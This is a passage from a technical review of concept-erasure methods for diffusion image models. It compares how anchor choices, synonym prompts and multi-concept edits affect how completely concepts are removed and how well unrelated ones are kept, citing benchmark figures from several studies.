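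The noise figures may be inflated because Lu and colleagues kept the best of 24 attempts for each prompt. However, even a standard sampler that adds an ordinary amount of random noise raised UCE's figure to 16.9%. A developer who tests an edit with only one sampling setting could therefore overestimate how completely it removed the concept.

Resistance to these tests may also come from general damage to the model. Gradient ascent and STEREO cut the model's accuracy on the other concepts by about a third, and a model that draws everything worse will also be worse at finishing pictures of springers. Having each edited model finish pictures of concepts it was meant to keep would help separate the two explanations.

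A third test masks the middle of a picture and has the model fill it in. After every edit, the classifier still recognised the concept in 62% to 69% of the results, but this is weak evidence because the mask covers only about a fifth of the picture and the rest still shows the concept. The CLIP score inside the mask is more useful. It was 29.5 for the unedited model, 26.9 after UCE and 22.7 after STEREO. The task-vector model did well on unfinished pictures but still filled in a recognisable *Starry Night*, so no single test is enough to show whether a concept is gone.

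Lu and colleagues also tracked what the model drew for the erased name as the edit grew stronger. With gradient ascent and task vectors, it often settled on one consistent replacement. The pictures varied more with ESD and drifted towards what the model draws without a prompt, which fits ESD's use of the empty prompt as a starting point. A named anchor would confuse this test, because a model that redirects "English springer" to "Clumber spaniel" should also draw one consistent replacement, even if its knowledge of springers is intact. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that avoidance can sometimes produce consistent alternatives.

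The study's evidence on redirection is therefore mainly about the empty prompt, because ESD builds its target from that prompt and the UCE edits also used an empty anchor.

*You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) offers a reason why thorough removal does so much damage to other concepts. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the internal activations for "horse", "pony" and "donkey" overlap, while those for "castle" lie apart from them. The paper concludes that removing one concept and keeping another are inherently linked when the two share internal structure. Its map reduces many dimensions to two, which can distort distances, but the conclusion agrees with the table above. It also suggests that close anchors may preserve the other spaniels partly because they leave most of the springer in place.

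*What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) also audits the internal activations of diffusion models with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that split them into separate features.

### What different anchors leave behind

A close anchor shares features with the erased concept, and those features can let the model still draw the concept when prompted with a synonym. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, SELECT chose "excavator" as the anchor for "garbage truck". After erasure, CLIP recognised a garbage truck in none of the pictures prompted with that name, but in 22% of those prompted with synonyms such as "refuse truck" and "trash truck". SELECT also chose "scooter" as the anchor for "motorcycle". CLIP then recognised a motorcycle in about 1.5% of pictures prompted with that name, but the published averages imply that it still did so in about 35% of those prompted with synonyms such as "motorbike".

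The anchor may not fully explain the motorcycle result. Zhang and colleagues also protected "moped" and "bicycle" in that edit, and protecting "moped" probably helps to preserve "motorbike". Even so, SELECT's anchors removed synonyms far better than the fixed anchors did across the nine objects. In pictures generated from synonyms, CLIP recognised the erased concept 7.6% of the time with SELECT's anchors, compared with 49.5% with the empty prompt as the anchor and 44.1% with "ground".

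Redirecting springers to a superclass anchor such as "dog" aims for only partial removal, because even a perfect edit would still produce some springers for prompts containing either "springer" or "dog".

Ordinary context words, which SELECT's filter is meant to guard against, can also bring a concept back. For example, Zhang and colleagues note that after "blood" is erased, a prompt with words such as "red", "wound" and "stain" may still produce blood stains or similar red patterns. They measure re-emergence as the share of images that CLIP classifies as the erased concept, and this share was generally higher for concepts with stronger contextual associations.

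The anchor matters even when the prompt doesn't name the erased concept, because the closed-form edit also shifts related words in a direction set by the anchor. If "blood" is redirected to "sap", the word "wound" moves slightly from blood towards sap. If "blood" is redirected to "red liquid", the whole shift is small, and a red liquid beside a wound looks like blood anyway. This is consistent with the example pictures, in which anchors with weaker links to the context words removed more of the blood.

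Removal can also be hard to define, as blood shows. A red stain on a bandage could be paint, but most viewers would see blood. A model that could never produce such a picture would have to lose the ability to depict red stains on bandages, and few developers would want that. Removal is easier to define for an English springer, because its markings identify it in almost any setting.

### Other wordings

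Users can get around an edit with ordinary prompts. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduces SEE, a benchmark built from everyday phrases. It takes 79 objects from the COCO image collection, groups them into 11 categories such as vehicles and food, and describes each object with every combination of size, colour and material, where each attribute has three options or can be left out. This gives 64 prompts per object, from "car" to "small red wooden car", and 5,056 in total.

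The benchmark defines completeness more broadly than most papers do. Under its definition, erasing "car" should also remove red cars, and erasing "vehicle" should also remove cars and buses. Saha and colleagues applied six methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 (UCE, RECE, MACE, SPM, ESD and AdvUnlearn, which trains against adversarial prompts) and generated four pictures for each prompt. They evaluated the pictures with CLIP and three vision-language models, whose results largely agreed.

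Across the erased objects and their variants, CLIP's recognition fell from 92.7% to between 23.1% (RECE) and 34.4% (SPM). The further a phrase was from the erased word, the more often the concept survived. After the edits erased "bird", for example, the models stopped generating birds for "a bird" but still generated them for "a red bird". One likely reason is that a word's embedding in CLIP's text encoder depends on the words before it, so "bird" has a different embedding after "red" than after "a", and an edit to one embedding only partly affects the other.

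Erasing a whole category failed almost completely. The table shows how often CLIP still recognised the category when the prompt named one of its members, with or without attributes.

| Erased category | Unedited model | Range across the six methods |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 95.7% | 91.6–95.4% |
| Animal | 92.6% | 89.7–94.8% |
| Food | 94.3% | 87.9–93.8% |
| Furniture | 97.0% | 89.4–97.0% |
| Electronic | 86.0% | 78.6–81.2% |
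| Kitchen | 94.5% | 58.9–66.1% |
| Indoor | 86.0% | 57.4–62.2% |

In seven of the 11 categories, every method left more than 80% of the pictures recognisable. (The paper's text gives six categories in one place and eight in another.) The edits changed almost nothing for vehicles and animals. If a model stops drawing vehicles for the prompt "a vehicle" but still draws a bicycle when prompted for one, it has not lost the concept of vehicles.

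The edits missed phrases that they should have covered, and they also damaged concepts that should have stayed. Recognition of those concepts fell from 92.2% to between 53.3% and 66.9%. After the models were edited to erase "blue couch", they could no longer draw a blue chair.

Saha and colleagues also found that the attributes of an erased object can move to something else in the picture. After "couch" was erased, one edited model drew two blue potted plants for the prompt "a blue couch and a potted plant". CLIP found the attribute on the wrong object in 35.0% of the unedited model's pictures, compared with 52.1% to 61.1% after the edits. The edit weakens the noun but not its adjective, so the adjective attaches to whatever remains. In attention maps for a wooden bench beside a bird, attention to the word "wooden" moves to the bird, and the model draws a wooden bird.

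These edits all used each method's default settings, so the benchmark doesn't show whether a different anchor for "vehicle" would have removed more cars. The simple formula suggests that changing the anchor could help only a little, because the share of the shift that reaches "bicycle" doesn't depend on the anchor.

A developer could also erase the variants. When Saha and colleagues erased all 63 variants of "couch" in one edit, the models still generated couches. Erasing the variants one after another worked better, although models edited with RECE and MACE still produced couch-like objects.

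### Erasing the other names too

CRCE (Coreference-Retention Concept Erasure), by Xue and colleagues, uses a language model to write two lists for each erased concept. The first list contains other ways of referring to the concept, including synonyms, subtypes and descriptions. For "Mickey Mouse" it could include "the first mouse character by Walt Disney", and for "dog" it includes "puppy" and "Chihuahua". The second contains similar concepts to keep, such as "cat" and "coyote". The language model also rates its confidence in each entry on five levels, which CRCE converts to weights from 0.2 to 1.

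The training loss adds two terms to ESD's:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{ESD} + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{c'} w_{c'}\,\lVert \epsilon_{\theta'}(c') - T(c_e)\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c_r} w_{c_r}\,\lVert \epsilon_{\theta'}(c_r) - \epsilon_{\theta}(c_r)\rVert^2$$

Here $c'$ is another name for the erased concept, $w$ is the confidence weight, and $T(c_e)$ is ESD's target for the main name, which lies beyond the empty-prompt prediction, away from the concept. All the names therefore share one anchor. At each step the program randomly samples five other names and three neighbours.

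The lists supply the information that the closed-form formula lacks, such as that "guide dog" should go and "cat" should stay.

Xue and colleagues tested CRCE on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 20 objects, 15 fictional characters and 15 celebrities. For each concept they used ten names and ten neighbours in training and held back five of each. A vision-language model classified each picture as showing the concept or not. The table gives the results for objects.

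| Method | Erased name | Related names in training | Held-back related names | Held-back neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 83.3% | 87.2% | 91.6% | 80.6% |
| ESD-x | 3.3% | 37.7% | 39.9% | 69.9% |
| MACE | 2.1% | 12.1% | 9.1% | 68.8% |
| CRCE, random nearby points | 26.7% | 58.1% | 62.4% | 84.8% |
| CRCE, fixed list | 8.8% | 19.3% | 32.2% | 72.4% |
| CRCE | 1.3% | 12.8% | 26.3% | 79.6% |

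CRCE, which builds on ESD-x, removed more of the related names than ESD-x did and kept more neighbouring concepts. But the model still drew the erased object for about a quarter of the related names it had not trained on. The 12.8% cited in the paper's discussion covers only names in the training list. The figure for untrained names is a better measure of how completely the concept was erased, because no list can include every way of describing an object such as a dog.

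MACE removed the held-back names more thoroughly, at 9.1%, but kept fewer neighbours. Its anchors in this test were generic words such as "sky" and "ground". That could help explain both results, but so could the parts of MACE that don't use an anchor.

The comparison version uses the same loss but replaces the language model's list of names with random points around the concept in CLIP's embedding space. It left 62.4% of the held-back names working, so nearness in that space is evidently a poor guide to which phrases mean the same thing.

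For celebrities, recognition under held-back descriptions fell to 1.3% with CRCE and 10.8% with ESD-x, but it was only 17.9% in the unedited model, so there was little to remove. For fictional characters, the two methods had nearly the same rates, at 7.5% and 7.7%. CRCE had a clearer advantage in preserving other concepts. It kept 87.0% of other celebrities recognisable, compared with 68.4% for ESD-x, and 80.3% of other characters, compared with 71.2%.

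CRCE still redirects names, but more of them, and training on varied names seems to carry over to some new ones. Finding out whether it reduces the model's underlying ability to draw a dog would take tests like those with unfinished pictures.

### Does the anchor change how well the erasure holds up?

Lu and colleagues compare erasure algorithms, as does the SEE benchmark. Nobody appears to have run tests like Lu's on models that differ only in their anchors.

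Farashah and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison. They found that deleting the explicit word instead of replacing it made attacks slightly more successful, but they tested only one concept, nudity, and two very similar sets of anchors.

Zhang and colleagues compared synonyms across anchors without changing SPEED's settings, but the lists of protected concepts changed along with the anchors. Their five-type experiment held everything else fixed, but its suppression score measures only the response to the erased concept itself.

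A fairly simple experiment, still missing, would be to erase the English springer four times with the same method and protected list, using a Clumber spaniel, "dog", a garbage truck and the empty prompt as the anchors. Each resulting model would then finish springer pictures that the original model began. If the Clumber spaniel model finishes them as springers far more often than the garbage truck model does, the close anchor preserves other concepts well partly because it erases less.

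## How should anchors be assigned when many concepts are erased together?

A developer erasing 100 celebrities can redirect them all to one shared anchor, such as "a person", or give each a separate anchor, such as another actor for each actor. Shared anchors are common for people and styles. *Differential Vector Erasure*, for example, replaces "a painting by" each artist with "a painting". A shared anchor needs no search. Separate anchors can be closer to each erased concept, and close anchors did less damage in the single-concept tests. But all the separate anchors have to work in the same set of weights.

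### Anchors that pull against each other

In the closed-form edit, the new matrix should satisfy $W't_1 = Wa_1$ for one erased concept and $W't_2 = Wa_2$ for another. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

$$W'(t_1-t_2) = W(a_1-a_2)$$

With a shared anchor, the right-hand side is zero, so the edited layer has to map the difference between the two erased concepts to zero. If both are actors, retained actors may depend on the same distinctions. With separate anchors, the layer has to map the difference between the erased concepts to the difference between their anchors. If the erased concepts are nearly identical and their anchors are far apart, the layer has to magnify a small difference, and it magnifies the same difference in retained concepts.

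Suppose the erased concepts are at $(1, 0)$ and $(0.96, 0.28)$, a retained neighbour is at $(0.96, -0.28)$, and $W$ is the identity matrix. The table shows how far the neighbour moves if the edit meets both equations exactly.

| Anchors | Positions | Shift of the neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Separate, in the same direction from their erased concepts | (0.6, 0.8) and (0.35, 0.94) | 0.89 |
| Shared | (0.6, 0.8) for both | 1.09 |
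| Separate, in opposite directions | (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) | 2.49 |

In both rows with separate anchors, each anchor is equally far from its erased concept (0.89), so the difference in damage comes from how the two redirections combine. Separate anchors can therefore be better or worse than a shared one. Real embeddings have more dimensions (hundreds), but erasing 100 names uses a good part of them.

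*SPEED* attributes the loss of image quality in fast edits of many concepts to conflicting objectives of this sort. Sun and colleagues measured the loss on Stable Diffusion 1.4 by erasing 10, 50 and 100 celebrities with several methods, each at its default settings. They then ran a celebrity detector on 500 pictures of erased people and 500 of retained people.

| Method | Erased people still recognised (10 / 50 / 100 erased) | Retained people recognised (10 / 50 / 100 erased) |
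|---|---|---|
| UCE | 2.5% / 38.9% / 58.7% | 90.9% / 88.3% / 76.8% |
| Concept Ablation | 25.5% / 1.9% / 0.8% | 87.3% / 32.3% / 11.1% |
| MACE | 1.9% / 3.8% / 8.0% | 96.7% / 93.2% / 91.6% |
| SPEED | 3.2% / 4.0% / 5.2% | 96.5% / 95.1% / 92.7% |
| Orthogonal Concept Erasure | 0.6% / 2.7% / 3.4% | 96.9% / 95.9% / 94.4% |

UCE got worse at both erasing and preserving as the list of concepts to erase grew, as conflicting equations would cause. Concept Ablation erased more but also lost most of the people it was meant to retain. The other three methods did much better, so the choice of editing method matters a great deal even before an anchor is chosen.

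### Anchors that are due for erasure themselves

A separate anchor can also be on the list of concepts to erase. Closed-form edits copy the original model's response to the anchor, so if a developer erases "cat" and "dog" together, with each as the other's anchor, a successful edit makes "cat" draw dogs and "dog" draw cats. The model can still draw both animals, under the wrong names. Erasing them one after the other doesn't solve this, because "cat" draws a dog after the first edit, and redirecting "dog" to the current model's "cat" leaves the dogs in place.

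These pairs are realistic. SELECT chose "dog" for "cat" and "cat" for "dog" when handling each concept alone. Sun and colleagues' anchors for the ten CIFAR-10 objects include horse for deer, deer for horse, truck for automobile and ship for truck. This caused no trouble because they erased the objects one at a time. If all ten were erased together, nine of the anchors would also be on the erased list, all except "sky", the anchor for airplane.

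Zhang and colleagues guard against this by telling SELECT's language model to avoid names on the erased list, and none of the anchors they print for their 100 celebrities is on it. They also dropped SELECT's lists of protected neighbours for celebrities and artists. These lists normally contain the siblings that SELECT doesn't use as the anchor, and Zhang and colleagues dropped them because some siblings of one erased celebrity were themselves due for erasure.

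Several concepts can also end up with the same or nearby anchors. SELECT picks each anchor independently, and the language model repeatedly returned the same people. Lupita Nyong'o is the anchor for about 15 celebrities, and Danny DeVito and Tilda Swinton are the anchors for five each. Six of the anchors are also retained celebrities. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that independently chosen anchors may affect overlapping, unprotected neighbourhoods, and suggest assigning anchors jointly in future work.

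### Separate anchors for 100 celebrities

Zhang and colleagues split 200 celebrities into 100 to erase and 100 to retain, and generated 25 pictures per person with Stable Diffusion 1.4. One version of each edit redirected all the erased celebrities to "a person", and the other used SELECT's separate anchors. The combined score is again the harmonic mean of removal and retention.

| Editor | Anchor | Erased faces recognised | Retained faces recognised | Combined score |
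|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 94.0% | 92.6% | 11.2 |
| SPEED | "A person" | 24.2% | 89.3% | 82.0 |
| SPEED | Separate | 12.7% | 88.7% | 88.0 |
| MACE | "A person" | 2.5% | 79.0% | 87.3 |
| MACE | Separate | 1.6% | 76.9% | 86.3 |

Under SPEED, separate anchors halved recognition of the erased faces and barely reduced recognition of the retained ones. Under MACE, the shared anchor has the better combined score. MACE's anchor-free stages had already removed most of the faces, so separate anchors could improve erasure only slightly, and they lowered retention by two percentage points.

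This tests the anchor more cleanly than SELECT's object experiment, because both versions protected the same 100 retained people. However, the test measured damage on pictures of those same people, so it can't show what happened to the thousands of celebrities on neither list, where many overlapping anchors might do the most harm.

Results also differed more between research groups than between anchor choices. Sun and colleagues used the same two lists of names and five prompt templates. Their run of SPEED with default settings left 5.2% of the erased faces recognisable and kept 92.7% of the retained ones, better on both counts than Zhang and colleagues' run with separate anchors. For MACE, Sun and colleagues recorded 8.0% and 91.6%, compared with 2.5% and 79.0% in Zhang and colleagues' version with "a person". A developer who sees a gain of a few points from new anchors should first check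 whether the editor's settings are good.

### Separate anchors for 100 artists

The artist test has the same design, with 100 erased styles, 100 retained styles, and "art" as the shared anchor. The style columns give CLIP scores, which should be low for erased styles and high for retained ones.

| Editor | Anchor | Erased styles | Retained styles | Difference | FID on everyday captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
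| None | None | 29.68 | 29.03 | −0.65 | not given |
| SPEED | "Art" | 26.93 | 28.63 | 1.70 | 13.62 |
| SPEED | Separate | 25.70 | 27.80 | 2.10 | 15.13 |
| MACE | "Art" | 22.47 | 28.20 | 5.73 | 9.88 |
| MACE | Separate | 21.82 | 28.06 | 6.23 | 13.45 |

Separate anchors improved the difference, the measure Zhang and colleagues use to rank them, under both editors. Under SPEED, though, the loss on retained styles tripled from 0.40 to 1.23 points, while the loss on erased styles grew by less than half, from 2.75 to 3.98. A stronger edit towards "art" might have achieved a similar result. The case for separate anchors is better under MACE, where retained styles lost only 0.14 points more. FID rose under both editors, so everyday pictures changed more.

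This test may compare one vague anchor with many specific but fairly arbitrary ones. Some of the specific anchors are descriptions that suit the artist, such as a robot illustration style for Brian Despain. Most are art movements, listed almost alphabetically from Academic Art to Vorticism beside an alphabetical list of artists. If the two lists line up, as the descriptions suggest, the anchor for Claude Monet is vaporwave, a style of internet art. A search for each artist's siblings seems unlikely to produce that order.

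### One anchor for everyone

Sun and colleagues erased the same 100 celebrities with their rotation method, using a different shared anchor each time. The anchor they chose, "celebrity", did slightly better overall than the others.

| Shared anchor | Erased faces recognised | Retained faces recognised | CLIP score on everyday captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 4.28% | 91.58% | 26.04 |
| "Car" | 4.48% | 94.68% | 25.85 |
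| "Cat" | 4.24% | 92.20% | 25.92 |
| "Person" | 3.85% | 94.50% | 26.40 |
| "Celebrity" | 3.44% | 94.42% | 26.33 |

It seems odd that "car" should keep more of the retained celebrities than the empty prompt, and as many as "person". Part of the explanation is how the method combines the erased concepts. It doesn't pair each name with an anchor. Let $R$ project onto all the directions that the erased names occupy after multiplication by the key matrix, and let $R_a$ do the same for the anchors. The erasure part of the objective finds the rotation $P$ that minimises

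$$\mathrm{tr}\big(P\,R\,(I-R_a)\big)$$

As in the single-concept formula, an unrelated anchor contributes almost nothing, so the edit mainly steers the model away from these people and doesn't have to reconcile a separate target for each.

That explains why an unrelated anchor can work, but not why "car" should beat the empty prompt. "Cat" is just as unrelated to actors and kept only 92.2% of the retained faces, close to the empty prompt's rate. Each retention rate comes from about 500 pictures, so chance alone would move it by about a percentage point, and the three-point lead of "car" is suggestive at best. "Car" also had the lowest CLIP score on everyday captions. The detector doesn't show whether a prompt for Adam Driver now produces a stranger or a car, which a developer would want to know.

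Changing how the method combined the concepts had a larger effect than changing the anchor word. A version that matched each erased name to its anchor individually left 7.6% of the erased faces recognisable and kept 91.4% of the retained ones. A version that treated the erased names as a group, with the same shared anchor, left 3.4% recognisable and kept 94.4%.

Methods without a replacement concept have the same problem with overlap. Upman and colleagues subtract a direction for each erased concept, so two related concepts can remove their common part twice. For example, if the directions are $(1, 0)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$, subtracting the components of the value $(1, 0)$ along both directions leaves $(-0.64, -0.48)$, which overshoots zero. Upman and colleagues suggest making the directions perpendicular first, which leaves exactly zero. *HOSE* (2026), which also edits by projection, warns that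 its results with several concepts may depend on how much the concepts overlap. In *HyperErase*, Sun, Zhong and colleagues (2026) instead train a second network that generates a small weight adjustment for each prompt, so no single frozen edit has to serve every erased concept.

### Anchors for two thousand concepts

Picking good anchors by hand is impractical for thousands of concepts. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing Thousands of Concepts*, erased 2,072 concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 in one edit: 949 celebrities, 693 artistic styles and 430 characters. They describe the method as free of predefined anchors, but by "anchor" they mean what the edit should preserve. The method still redirects each erased concept to something else, which a program constructs and they call a mapping.

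The program inserts the concept's name into 2,582 sentence templates. The text encoder gives the name a slightly different embedding in each sentence, and the program fits a mixture of Student's t-distributions, which allow for more outliers than normal distributions do, to these embeddings. Embeddings from the dense region, which holds 90% of the probability, count as the concept to erase. Embeddings from the sparse outer region represent the nearby concepts that the edit should preserve, so nobody has to list them.

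The position of this boundary controls the trade-off between removal and preservation. Seo and colleagues tested several positions by erasing 50 celebrities. With the boundary at 70%, a detector still recognised 2.3% of the erased faces. At 90% it recognised 0.2%. At 99.9% that figure hardly improved, but recognition of retained celebrities fell from 89.4% to 82.5%.

To build the replacement, the program looks through a pool of other concepts for the one most similar to the erased concept, as long as their cosine similarity is at most 0.3. It then adds that concept's two closest neighbours and checks that the three are similar enough to blend without producing poor images. For Chris Evans, an example in the paper uses Tom Cruise, Leonardo DiCaprio and Chris Hemsworth. Finally, the program computes the map that moves the erased cloud onto the combined cloud of the three with the least total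 movement:

$$z \mapsto Az + b$$

Such a map can shift, turn and stretch a cloud but can't split it into three, so the result lies between the three actors. In the paper's example pictures, an unrestricted map gives faces that match the individual actors, whereas this map gives a new face, which avoids SELECT's problem of replacing one real person with another. The program also restores the length of the new embeddings, because an average of several directions is shorter than any one of them.

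The blend is for anonymity and doesn't improve the scores. Redirecting each of the 50 celebrities to one other concept left 0.2% of the erased faces recognisable, the same as with a blend of three, and preserved 89.6% of the retained faces, compared with 89.4% for the blend. With ten concepts in the blend, 3.9% of the erased faces remained recognisable.

A small network applies the redirection before the text embeddings reach the key and value matrices. It has eight sub-networks and uses six for each embedding, so different concepts can get different corrections. This avoids much of the conflict that arises when a single matrix is used for every concept. When Seo and colleagues used a plain linear layer with the same number of parameters instead, 7.9% of the erased faces remained. They also add noise to the original weights and train the network to compensate, so removing the network ruins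 the images the model generates.

In the full test, 203 people each judged whether the concept was still present in 40 pictures and whether the quality had held up. Seo and colleagues report that their method was the best at removing celebrities and styles and comparable to earlier methods at removing characters. The 8,120 judgements cover several methods and more than 3,000 erased and retained concepts, so they support averages but provide little evidence about any one concept.

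Seo and colleagues drew the mapping concepts from the same pools as the erased ones, but kept them off both the erased list and the test's list of retained concepts. This rules out swaps like the one between cat and dog, and it means the test doesn't measure damage to the people and styles used as replacements. It also limits the supply of replacements. The celebrity pool has 2,306 names, so setting aside 949 to erase and 325 to test retention left at most 1,032.
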